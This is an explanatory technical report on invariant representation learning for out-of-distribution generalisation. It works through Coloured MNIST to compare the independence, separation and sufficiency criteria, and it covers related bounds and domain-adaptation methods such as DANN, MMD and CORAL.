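# Independence, separation and sufficiency: three criteria for representations that generalise out of distribution

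## Environments, spurious correlations and the three criteria

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data that arose under different conditions from its training data. Models often lack this ability. For example, a network that classifies X-rays accurately in one hospital may do badly in another. Some remedies try to make the model's representation, the set of features it computes from its input to make a prediction, "invariant", meaning that some statistical property of the representation stays the same across conditions. Researchers have proposed three such properties, called independence, separation and sufficiency, but on most data a useful representation cannot have all three at once.

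An environment (often called a "domain") is a condition under which data is collected, such as a hospital, a camera or a year. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) gives the example of a network that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed markedly between clinics, particularly in how it rejected cases as too uncertain. The likely causes included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops that widen the pupil. In the usual notation, the photograph is the input X, the patient's true condition is the label Y, and the clinic is the environment E. A model is trained on data from some environments and tested on data from another.

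Bad lighting makes a photograph harder to read, but lighting causes a subtler problem when it is associated with the disease. Wang and Veitch imagine a clinic whose staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. Brightness then predicts the disease in that clinic, and a network can use it to lower its training error. Wang and Veitch call a factor like lighting spurious (S here) because it affects the input and is associated with the label but has no effect on the label. The association is a spurious correlation when it changes from one environment to another.

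*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known illustration of a spurious correlation. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can separate the two animals by the colour of the ground, and it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The background is a strong clue in both countries, and the difference in its strength is the only sign in the data that it might fail elsewhere.

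In domain generalisation, the learner receives labelled data from several training environments but no data from the test environment. In domain adaptation, it also receives unlabelled inputs from the test environment.

### Ordinary training, and a data set on which it fails

A model of the kind at issue has two parts. An encoder turns the input X into the representation Z, and a classifier turns Z into a probability for each possible label. The usual way to train both is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write R_e(f) for the average loss of a model f in environment e, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM pools the training data and picks the model with the lowest average loss on the pool. With two training environments of equal size, that means

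minimise R_1(f) + R_2(f).

Arjovsky and colleagues set a harder goal, the lowest possible loss in the worst environment, including environments that nobody has sampled:

minimise the maximum of R_e(f) over all environments e.

If every environment had the same distribution, the two goals would coincide. To show how much they can differ, Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped it at random in 25% of cases to get the final label, Y. They coloured the image red if Y was 1 and green if Y was 0, but swapped the colour at random at a rate that depended on the environment: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Because the colour depends on the final label, including its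 random flips, it carries information about the label that the digit's shape cannot supply.

The pictures themselves matter little to the argument. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, the digit group and the colour, and with two bits one can work out by hand what ERM will do. (The figures below treat the two labels as equally common.)

A rule that uses only the digit group is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that uses only the colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, so it is right 85% of the time on the pooled training data, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. ERM compares averages over the pooled data, so it selects the colour rule, with 85% accuracy against 75% for the digit rule.

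Even when it uses both bits, the best rule on the pool always predicts the label indicated by the colour, and the digit group only raises or lowers the confidence of that prediction. The colour multiplies the odds for its label by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, while the digit group multiplies the odds for its label by 0.75/0.25, which is 3. When they disagree, the odds favour the colour's label by about 1.9 to 1.

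In practice ERM usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true label. The average loss on the pool is 0.562 using the digit group alone, 0.423 using colour alone, and 0.354 using both. So the best model under cross-entropy uses both bits and gives more weight to colour. Its loss rises to 1.38 in the test environment, compared with 0.693 for a model that assigns each label a probability of one half for every image.

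The results for trained networks roughly match the calculation. Arjovsky and colleagues report that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. No rule that uses only colour and digit group can beat 85% on fresh data from the pool, so the training accuracy above that level presumably comes from memorised images. The same kind of network, trained on grey versions of the images, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment.

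The learner could have used the difference between 90% and 80% as a warning, but pooling the data removes it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that data sets often lose such differences before training starts. The digits in MNIST came from different groups of writers, which could have been treated as environments, but the makers of MNIST shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would be similar. A learner in the domain-adaptation setting would have another warning, because colour and digit group agree in 67.5% of the pooled training images but only 30% of the test images, and counting this requires no labels.

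### Mutual information and conditional independence

The three criteria are statements about which variables carry information about which others. The mutual information I(A;B) measures how much knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty,

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B).

The mutual information I(A;B) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The conditional version, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), measures how much information B adds about A once C is known. When it is zero, A and B are conditionally independent given C.

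Independence and conditional independence are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. The table gives the expected counts among 1,000 images from each training environment of Coloured MNIST.

| | Colour matches label in 90% | Colour matches label in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1, red | 450 | 400 |
| Label 1, green | 50 | 100 |
| Label 0, red | 50 | 100 |
| Label 0, green | 450 | 400 |
| All red images | 500 | 500 |

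Half of the images in each environment are red, so colour alone gives no information about the environment, and I(E;S) = 0. Among images with label 1, however, 450 of 500 are red in one environment and 400 of 500 in the other. Colour and environment are therefore dependent given the label, with I(E;S|Y) = 0.423 − 0.413, or about 0.01 nats. Conditioning on the label can also remove a dependence. Colour and digit group are correlated overall because both depend on the label, but they are independent given the label.

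In the pooled data, colour carries 0.270 nats of information about the label, about 27 times that 0.01. To discard colour because its relation to the label varies across environments, a method has to detect this small effect even though colour's much larger predictive value favours keeping it.

The probabilities are known here, but with real data they must be estimated, and conditional independence is hard to establish from a sample. No test of conditional independence can control its false-alarm rate for every distribution and still have power against every alternative, so any useful guarantee needs further assumptions about the data. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) takes this general theorem as a constraint on its own method.

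### The three criteria

For a representation Z, the criteria are as follows.

- Independence, I(E;Z) = 0: the features have the same distribution in every environment.
- Separation, I(E;Z|Y) = 0: among examples with the same label, the features have the same distribution in every environment.
- Sufficiency, I(E;Y|Z) = 0: examples with the same features have the same label probabilities in every environment.

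Wang and Veitch use longer names for the same conditions: marginal distribution invariance, conditional distribution invariance and sufficiency invariance.

*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) calculates all of these quantities for Coloured MNIST. If Z is the digit group, all three are zero. If Z is the colour, independence holds, but separation and sufficiency each fail by 0.00997 nats. Enforcing independence alone would therefore not favour the digit over the colour. If Z is the whole image, all three criteria fail, independence by 0.00143 nats, separation by 0.00997 and sufficiency by 0.00854. Sufficiency fails, for example, on red images of low digits, where the two clues conflict. Such an image has label 1 in 75% of cases in one training environment and 57% in the other, so no single predicted probability is correct in both.

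The digit group meets all three criteria because the labels in this data set are equally common in every environment. Real data seldom oblige.

None of the criteria requires the representation to be useful. An encoder that gives the same output for every image always satisfies independence and separation, and on Coloured MNIST it also satisfies sufficiency. Researchers therefore also require accuracy on the training data, usually by adding to the training loss a penalty for violating the chosen criterion.

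### Where the names come from

The names of the three criteria come from research on fairness in automated decisions. In that research, a protected attribute such as race or sex takes the place of E, and a score, such as a credit score, takes the place of Z. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of non-discrimination, and argue that these reduce to essentially three.

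Independence corresponds to demographic parity, under which a bank accepts the same share of applicants from every group. Separation corresponds to equalised odds, under which the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed cases are each the same in every group. Sufficiency corresponds to calibration by group, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group turn out positive. Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration, since it requires only that this percentage be the same in every group, but one can always relabel the scores of a sufficient classifier so that they are calibrated.

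The ideas are older than machine learning. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary, who studied bias in college admission tests, asked whether knowing a student's group improved the prediction of grades from test scores, which is a linear version of sufficiency. They drew public attention in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica judged COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal justice, by its false positive rates in different groups, in effect applying part of separation. The software's maker replied that the score was calibrated by group, which is in effect sufficiency.

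The mathematics is the same when environments replace groups, but the purpose is different. Someone who audits a credit score cares about the groups in the data, whereas someone who trains a classifier on two hospitals cares about how it will perform in a third. A criterion that holds in the first two hospitals is only evidence about the third. Barocas and colleagues observe, for example, that ordinary training often produces sufficiency without special effort, provided that the features reveal which group a person belongs to. This is welcome in an audit but can be worthless for generalisation. If every image carried a mark that identified its training environment, a network could learn a separate use of colour for each environment, satisfy sufficiency in both, and still fail in a third.

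### Two other meanings of "sufficient"

In statistics and information theory, a sufficient representation keeps all the information the input contains about the label. Achille and Soatto (2017) use the word this way in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*. Translated into this report's notation, their condition is I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), or equivalently I(X;Y|Z) = 0, and it does not involve the environment.

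On Coloured MNIST the two meanings give opposite verdicts. The whole image is sufficient in Achille and Soatto's sense, as any input trivially is, and it fails the environment criterion. The digit group passes the environment criterion but gives up 0.208 nats of what the pooled training images contain about the label, namely everything that colour adds. A loss of this kind, I(X;Y|Z), goes by the name of information loss. (The "separation" in Achille and Soatto's title is unrelated as well: it refers to the practice in control engineering of estimating the state of a system separately from deciding what to do about it.)

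A representation can meet the sufficiency criterion without determining the label, whereas a sufficient cause guarantees its effect. The digit group satisfies I(E;Y|Z) = 0 even though it predicts the wrong label a quarter of the time, because its error rate is the same in every environment.

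## How a penalty on training data bears on error in a new environment

Federici and colleagues use three inequalities to connect a penalty on training data to error in a new environment. These identify what the penalty has to reduce. The last step of their argument depends on an assumption that nobody can check from training data alone.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let T equal 1 for training examples and 0 for test examples. Whether an example enters the training data may depend on its input, label and environment, and on chance. Federici and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict cholesterol from blood pressure, using only the records of patients who complained of chest pain. These patients have higher cholesterol than other people with the same blood pressure, so the model overestimates cholesterol for everyone else.

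The total shift between training and test is the information that T carries about the input and the label together. It has two parts:

I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

I(X;T) measures covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs. I(Y;T|X) measures concept shift, a change in the label probabilities for a given input. The cholesterol model fails because of concept shift.

Coloured MNIST has both covariate shift and concept shift. If its two training environments and its test environment are equally common, the total shift is 0.283 nats. Covariate shift accounts for 0.064 nats, because colour and digit group agree less often in the test images. The other 0.219 nats are concept shift. For instance, among images whose colour and digit group are both associated with label 1 in training, 94% of the training images have label 1, but only 25% of the test images do.

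### Why a perfect fit to training data produces test error

"Error" here means avoidable error: a model's average cross-entropy on some data, minus the lowest average that any model with the same input could reach on that data. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's.) Proposition 1 states that for any model

training error + test error ≥ I(Y;T|X) / (1 − α),

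where α is the smaller of P(T=0) and P(T=1).

A model gives only one set of label probabilities for each input. If the right probability is 94% in training and 25% in the test environment, no single number is right for both. The best compromise is the average of the two, weighted by how often the input occurs in each environment. A model that makes this compromise for every input has a weighted error of I(Y;T|X), and every other model does worse. Since neither error has a weight above 1 − α, dividing by 1 − α gives a lower bound on the unweighted sum of the training and test errors.

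On Coloured MNIST, the training and test errors must add up to at least 0.33 nats. If a model fits the training distribution perfectly, all of its error is on the test data, and by the weighted version of the inequality that error is at least 0.66 nats. The actual error is 1.10 nats. More training data from the same environments would not help, because it only brings the model closer to the training distribution.

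### What a representation discards and what it gets wrong

An encoder can help by withholding information from the classifier, but this has a cost. Proposition 2 separates the two effects:

test error ≤ I_test(X;Y|Z) + latent test error.

I_test(X;Y|Z) is the information loss measured on test data. The latent test error is the classifier's error on test data when we treat Z as the input. The same inequality holds for training data.

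For a deterministic encoder, the total error equals the sum, because the only sources of error are useful information the encoder discards and mistakes the classifier makes with what remains. If the encoder adds random noise, the model averages the classifier's predictions over that noise. This averaging can lower the expected cross-entropy but never raise it, so the total error may be smaller than the sum.

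The table applies this to four encoders on Coloured MNIST. Each has the classifier that best fits the training data, and all figures are in nats.

| What Z keeps | Training information loss | Latent concept shift | Test information loss | Latent test error | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit group | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Colour | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
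| Digit group | 0.21 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

The digit group does best even though it loses more information than colour does. Its total error is not zero because it ignores colour, which is also informative in the test environment, but in the opposite direction from training. A model that learned the training relation therefore uses colour in the wrong direction. Even a constant encoder does better than both encoders that keep colour.

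### From latent concept shift to latent test error

Nobody can measure the latent test error during training, because it depends on test labels. Proposition 3 bounds it using latent concept shift, I(Y;T|Z), which is concept shift with Z in place of X. The bound uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, which runs from 0 to 0.693 nats. For a particular value z of the representation,

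√JSD(test, classifier) ≤ √(I(Y;T|Z=z) / 2α) + √(latent training error at z / 2),

where "test" stands for the true label probabilities given z in the test data, and "classifier" for the predicted ones.

The square root of this divergence behaves like a distance, so the distance from the classifier's probabilities to the true test probabilities is at most the sum of two others: the distance from the classifier's probabilities to the true training probabilities, and the distance from there to the true test probabilities. The latent training error limits the first distance, which ordinary training reduces. The latent concept shift limits the second, which only a change of encoder can reduce. For colour alone, with a classifier that fits the training data perfectly, the bound on the divergence is 0.42 and the true value is 0.32.

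A small divergence also keeps the latent test error small, unless the classifier gives almost no probability to a label that does occur.

### The general objective

A good encoder therefore keeps as much information about the label as it can while removing latent concept shift. Federici and colleagues write the methods they compare as versions of one objective:

minimise (prediction loss on training data) + λ × (penalty on the encoder).

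The ideal penalty would be I(Y;T|Z), but it cannot be estimated from training data because T equals 1 for every training example. The three criteria instead use the environment label and penalise quantities measured on training data: I(E;Z) for independence, I(E;Z|Y) for separation and I(E;Y|Z) for sufficiency. If selection depends only on the environment and chance, I(E;Y|Z) is an upper limit on latent concept shift. Under the same condition, separation gives a similar limit once the change in label frequencies is added, but independence gives no such guarantee.

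The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the training loss. At λ = 0 the objective reduces to ERM. On Coloured MNIST, moving from the whole image to the digit group raises the training loss by 0.208 nats and lowers the sufficiency penalty by only 0.00854, so the move lowers the objective only if λ exceeds about 24. A method that uses the right criterion can therefore still fail because λ is too small.

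### Compression without environment labels

The information bottleneck uses the same objective with I(X;Z), the amount of information that Z keeps about the input, as the penalty. It does not use E, so it is a useful control for testing whether compression alone is enough or environment labels are needed.

Compression has some justification, because by Proposition 1 a model that keeps everything and fits the training data must make errors under concept shift. Any remedy therefore has to discard something that is predictive in training, but the bottleneck provides no way to select the right information to discard. On Coloured MNIST, discarding colour reduces the concept shift from 0.219 nats to zero, while discarding the digit group raises it to 0.283. The total shift is 0.283 nats whether the model sees both features or only colour. With both features, 0.064 nats of it appears as a change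 in the inputs. Colour on its own is evenly split in every environment, so all of the shift becomes concept shift.

The bottleneck favours the wrong feature here, because colour and digit group each take one bit to store and colour predicts the training labels better. Among the four encoders in the table, the penalised loss is lowest for the whole image when λ is below about 0.11, for colour alone when λ is between 0.11 and 0.39, and for the constant encoder above that, so no value of λ selects the digit group.

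Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that discarding information can even create concept shift where there was none. The label probability given z can change even if the label probabilities for each full input never do. It is an average over all the inputs that the encoder maps to z, weighted by how common they are, and those weights can change. Suppose an encoder merges two kinds of retinal photograph, one with a 90% rate of disease and the other with a 10% rate. If the first kind makes up three quarters of the merged group in training and one quarter in testing, the rate given z falls from 70% to 30%.

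Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, measured the effect of a stronger bottleneck on PACS, a set of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in which each style serves in turn as the test environment. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 to 100 lowered average accuracy from 88.1% to 86.5% to 75.8%. Most of the loss came from sketches, where accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs stayed above 97%. They argue that the most compressed representation keeps just enough information to label the training pictures. If textures or backgrounds are enough, the encoder drops the shapes needed to recognise a sketch. The experiment did not include a weight of zero, so it shows that strong compression reduces accuracy but not whether slight compression improves it.

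Compression can still help when combined with other conditions. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) considers a label that always equals one binary feature and usually equals another. Every linear classifier that gives the first feature more weight than the second makes no training errors, however many training environments there are. But if the second feature can change arbitrarily, only the classifier that ignores it is safe. A bottleneck can favour this classifier because its score takes two values, while the scores of the others take four. The paper proves that combining a bottleneck with an invariance condition gives generalisation in linear classification, provided that the training data cover the feature values that occur in testing.

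So the two results conflict less than they seem to. In the setting of the proof, the stable feature predicts the label at least as well as anything else, so compression removes a redundant clue. On Coloured MNIST, compression keeps the spurious clue because it predicts the label better in training than the stable feature does.

### When every training cow stands on grass

Unlike the bottleneck, the three environment criteria use the environment to choose what information to discard, but they assume that a constraint that holds in the training environments also holds outside them. For example, if I(E;Y|Z) is zero on the training data, it is assumed to be zero in general.

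Federici and colleagues show how this fails, using the example of cows and camels from earlier literature. Suppose an image contains only animal features, such as horns or humps, and a background of grass or sand. The photographs come from several locations, but in all of them every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Background and animal then predict the label equally well, so the prediction loss gives no reason to prefer the animal. The penalties give no reason either. In every location the background determines the label and the label determines the background, always in the same way, so the background satisfies both sufficiency and separation. It also satisfies independence if cows are equally common in each location. If they are not, the background violates independence by exactly the same amount as an animal feature that identifies the species, so even a very large λ cannot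 remove the background from Z.

In the earlier example of two countries, the background can be detected as a spurious feature because the correlation differs between them, at 80% in one and 90% in the other. A correlation that is the same in every training country can go undetected even if it is imperfect. If 90% of cows stood on grass in every training country, and the same share of camels stood on sand, the background would satisfy both sufficiency and separation.

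Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a general version for a linear model with Gaussian noise. Each spurious feature in their model is the label times some strength, plus noise, and the strength may vary between environments. If the strength is the same in all training environments, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. If it varies in enough directions to expose every spurious feature, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the variation, so environments that differ half as much require four times as many examples. Adding a different hospital therefore helps more than adding near-copies of an existing one.

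Their simulations are consistent with this. When 4 of 20 features were invariant, the tested method found all of them if the environments differed strongly, but only 20% if the environments hardly differed. Picking four features at random would also find 20% on average.

Their Coloured MNIST results are harder to interpret. They compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that aims at sufficiency. When colour was equally predictive in all training environments, accuracy on the worst group was 54% for ERM and 61% for IRM. When the environments were very different, it was 76% and 84%. IRM's lead grew by only one percentage point, and IRM was ahead even when colour's predictiveness did not vary between environments, which left it no variation to use. Diverse environments probably help ERM as well, because pooling them weakens the spurious correlation between colour and label.

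A low penalty is also weak evidence of invariance when the training environments differ only slightly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes that when an encoder relies on spurious features, the penalty IRM uses in practice can still be small across similar training environments but large in the test environment. Vuong and colleagues conclude that with few training environments one cannot verify the conditions that would guarantee generalisation, and that a penalty can only make generalisation more likely.

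### Overlap between training and test features

Proposition 3 compares training and test label probabilities at the same z, so it applies only to values of z that occur in both. If a value never occurs in training, the training data define no label probabilities for it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that concept shift, commonly defined as the average gap between the training and test labelling rules, can then take arbitrary values.

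Mutual information has a different defect. If training and test data share no inputs, the input alone determines T, so I(Y;T|X) is zero however the labels change. For the same reason, an encoder that preserved some mark found only on test images would have zero latent concept shift, and Proposition 3 would give no guarantee.

Thin overlap is nearly as bad. Federici and colleagues define α by the overall shares of training and test data, but at a particular z their proof requires the smaller of the two shares among examples with that z. Suppose that only 1% of the examples with some z come from training, and that their label is always 1 in training and always 0 in testing. The latent concept shift at z is only 0.056 nats, even though every prediction learned in training for that z is wrong in testing. With α = 0.01, the bound on the divergence is 2.8, which rules nothing out because the divergence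 cannot exceed 0.693.

Overlap in Z is not enough if the encoder produced it by discarding information needed to predict the test labels. Johansson and colleagues take points in a square centred on zero, with label 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The training points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the test points lie in the other two. An encoder may keep either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. Each coordinate has the same distribution in training and testing, and each allows a perfect training score, because every training point on the left is also in the upper half. A classifier that learned from the vertical coordinate is still right on every test point, while one that learned from the horizontal coordinate is wrong on every test point. Even unlabelled test data would not distinguish the two encoders.

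Linking a penalty on training data to error in a new environment requires a further assumption. Vuong and colleagues assume that the training environments together cover every value of the features that cause the label, though no single environment has to. Ahuja and colleagues prove that linear classification needs such coverage. If a gap separates the two classes in training, many boundaries fit the data equally well, and test points may fall in the gap. Linear regression is easier, because a line fitted on one range of values also determines the predictions outside that range.

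Chen and Xia measure how close training and test inputs are instead of requiring them to overlap exactly. They pair training inputs with nearby test inputs using optimal transport, which keeps the total distance between partners small, and define concept shift as the average difference between the partners' label distributions. Test error is then at most the training error plus a multiple of the distance and a multiple of the concept shift, provided that neither the model's output nor the loss changes too abruptly. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families, tested it on 120 others, and attributed its failures mainly to concept shift. But estimating that shift requires labelled test examples, so in domain generalisation the bound can only be used to explain failures afterwards, not as a training penalty.

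## Independence: the same distribution of features in every environment

Independence, I(E;Z) = 0, is the only one of the three criteria that does not involve the label. It holds when the features of a retinal photograph carry no information about which clinic it came from. It therefore forbids any feature that is more common in one environment than in another, whatever the reason. This excludes the tint of a particular camera, as intended, but it can also exclude features that identify the disease. If 30% of patients are ill in one clinic and 10% in another, a feature that identified the disease perfectly would carry 0.032 nats of information about the clinic and so violate the criterion.

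Independence also permits unhelpful representations. A constant representation satisfies it, as does the colour in Coloured MNIST, so a network could meet the criterion exactly and still predict from colour alone.

The main practical advantage of independence is that measuring I(E;Z) requires no labels. In domain adaptation, a method can therefore compare the features of training inputs with those of unlabelled test inputs. A bound on test error also provides a theoretical argument for doing so.

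### The Ben-David bound

In this section "error" means the share of examples that a classifier labels wrongly. (Papers on domain adaptation call the training environment the source domain and the test environment the target domain.) Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a fixed set of two-class classifiers, such as all linear ones. With unlimited data, their bound for every classifier h in the set is

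test error of h ≤ training error of h + D + J.

D measures how much the training and test inputs differ. Any two classifiers in the set disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the test inputs, and D is the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs. J, the joint error, is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the set can reach.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that reaches J.

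1. On test data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So the test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus their disagreement on test data.
2. By the definition of D, their disagreement on test data is at most their disagreement on training data plus D.
3. Wherever they disagree on training data, one of them is wrong. So that disagreement is at most the training error of h plus the training error of h*.

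Adding these up gives the training error of h, plus D, plus the two errors of h*, which sum to J.

Ordinary training reduces the first term. The second term can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone. Ben-David and colleagues define its distance, D, through a limited set of classifiers because the usual distance between distributions considers every possible region of the input space, and no finite sample can estimate that accurately for arbitrary distributions. Estimating D from a sample still adds a further term to the bound. For linear classifiers on 200 features, with a million unlabelled inputs from each environment and 95% confidence, that term is about 0.31, which is very large for a bound on an error rate. The bound is therefore more useful as a guide to designing methods than as a guarantee.

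J depends on test labels, so a learner in this setting cannot compute it. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, gives an earlier version of the bound. It assumes that J is small for any reasonable representation, on the grounds that in realistic problems the labelling rule is similarly simple in both environments. This assumption is often plausible for a fixed representation, which is the case the paper's theorem covers.

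J is no longer fixed once the encoder is also trained. Johansson and colleagues show that restricting the classifiers to those that work through Z cannot raise D or lower J, because D is the largest disagreement gap among the classifiers, J is their lowest joint error, and the restricted classifiers are a subset of the original ones. A method that reduces the training error and D may therefore raise J by more than it reduces the other two combined, and this could not be detected from the data available to the method.

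The earlier paper also reports an experiment on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word with its grammatical function. The labelled data were 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the test data were biomedical abstracts. To estimate the distance between the two kinds of text, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

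| Representation | Training loss | Distance between environments | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 features | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning, which describes each feature by how often it occurs with features that are common in both kinds of text, had the lowest test error. The random projection made the two kinds of text almost as hard to tell apart, but it lost so much information about grammar that its test error was more than double that of the original features. Making features similar across the two kinds of text is therefore not enough without a low training loss. However, with only three representations and one pair of text types, the experiment illustrates the bound but hardly tests it.

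### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has an encoder, a classifier and a discriminator, which is a second classifier that predicts the environment from Z. The objective is

(label loss) − λ × (discriminator loss),

where training minimises over the encoder and the classifier, and maximises over the discriminator. One training step goes as follows.

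1. The encoder computes Z for some labelled training inputs and some unlabelled test inputs.
2. The classifier predicts the labels of the training inputs, and the discriminator predicts the environment of every input.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier to lower the label loss, and the discriminator to lower the discriminator loss.
4. It adjusts the encoder to lower the label loss and to raise the discriminator loss.

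Standard software for neural networks only minimises, so the encoder's part of the last step needs a device called a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the discriminator. When the network computes its predictions, this layer passes Z on unchanged. When the software then works backwards to find how each parameter affects the loss, the layer multiplies whatever comes back from the discriminator by −1. With step size μ, the encoder's parameters change by

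−μ × (gradient of the label loss − λ × gradient of the discriminator loss).

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which first described the gradient reversal layer, multiplies the gradient by −λ in that layer. The weight λ therefore affects only the encoder and does not change the discriminator's step size.

The connection to the criterion is exact if the discriminator is as good as it can be. The lowest cross-entropy that any discriminator can reach is H(E|Z), so

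I(E;Z) = H(E) − (lowest possible discriminator loss).

With two equally common environments, H(E) is 0.693 nats. If the best discriminator has a loss of 0.693, it does no better than chance and independence holds. If a discriminator reaches a loss of 0.5, the features carry at least 0.19 nats about the environment. A weak or badly trained discriminator has a higher loss than the best one, which makes the dependence look smaller than it is. A discriminator at chance level is therefore only weak evidence of independence. Ganin and colleagues note that the theory applies only if the discriminator is at least as flexible as the classifier.

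"Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" demonstrates its method, DANN, on a small artificial problem. The training points form two interlocking crescents, one for each label, and the test points form the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the training crescents but misclassified part of the rotated ones. A DANN of the same size, trained also on the rotated points without their labels, classified both sets perfectly.

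In domain generalisation there are no test inputs to align, so the discriminator distinguishes between the training environments instead. The bound then gives less support, because the penalty reduces D between the training environments but reduces D between training and test only if the test environment differs from the training environments in ways that they already differ from one another.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and CORAL

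Two other penalties do without a discriminator. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of functions of the features. In the definition that *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives, for feature distributions P and Q,

MMD(P,Q) = the largest value of (average of f under P − average of f under Q),

where f ranges over all functions of size at most 1 in a space fixed by a kernel. A kernel k(a,b) is a measure of how similar two points are. Nobody has to search for the best f, because the square of the discrepancy has a simple form:

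MMD² = E[k(z,z′)] + E[k(u,u′)] − 2E[k(z,u)].

Here z and z′ are independent draws from one environment, and u and u′ from the other. The formula adds the average similarity within each environment and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) adds this quantity to the training loss for the last three layers of an image network, where features are most specific to the training data. Comparing every pair of examples would take time proportional to the square of the sample size, so the paper splits the examples into groups of four, two from each environment, and averages over the groups, which takes time proportional to the sample size.

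The differences MMD can detect depend on the kernel. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but with a linear kernel it can also be zero when they differ. This is because MMD with a linear kernel compares only the means.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares how the features vary and co-vary. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compute the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of the d features in the two environments and use the penalty

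‖C₁ − C₂‖² / 4d²,

where the double bars mean that one squares the difference between each pair of entries and adds up the results. The method is still in use: *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies it to the recognition of radioactive isotopes from gamma-ray spectra.

A single feature is enough to compare these penalties. In each row below, the feature always identifies the environment, so I(E;Z) is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/2).

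| Environment 1 | Environment 2 | MMD², linear kernel | CORAL | MMD², Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Always 0 | −1 or 1, equally often | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 0 in 75% of cases, otherwise −2 or 2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

CORAL is zero in the first row because a shift in the mean leaves the covariance unchanged. In the third row the mean and the variance both match, and only the Gaussian kernel detects a difference. But this kernel can also fail in practice if it is too wide. Making it ten times as wide reduces the 0.35 in the second row to 0.00007, so training would put almost no pressure on an encoder to remove the difference. Long and colleagues use a weighted mixture of kernels instead of a single one.

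Sun and Saenko choose λ so that the label loss and the penalty are about equal at the end of training. They tested the method on Office, a set of images of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon product pages, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Across the six ways of training on one of these three sources and testing on another, average accuracy was 70.1% with no adaptation, 71.3% with the method of Long and colleagues and 72.1% with CORAL.

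CORAL's largest gain came from training on Amazon images and testing on webcam images, where accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.4%. The gain was less than five percentage points even though the distance between the covariances was at least 100 times smaller with the penalty than without it.

### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

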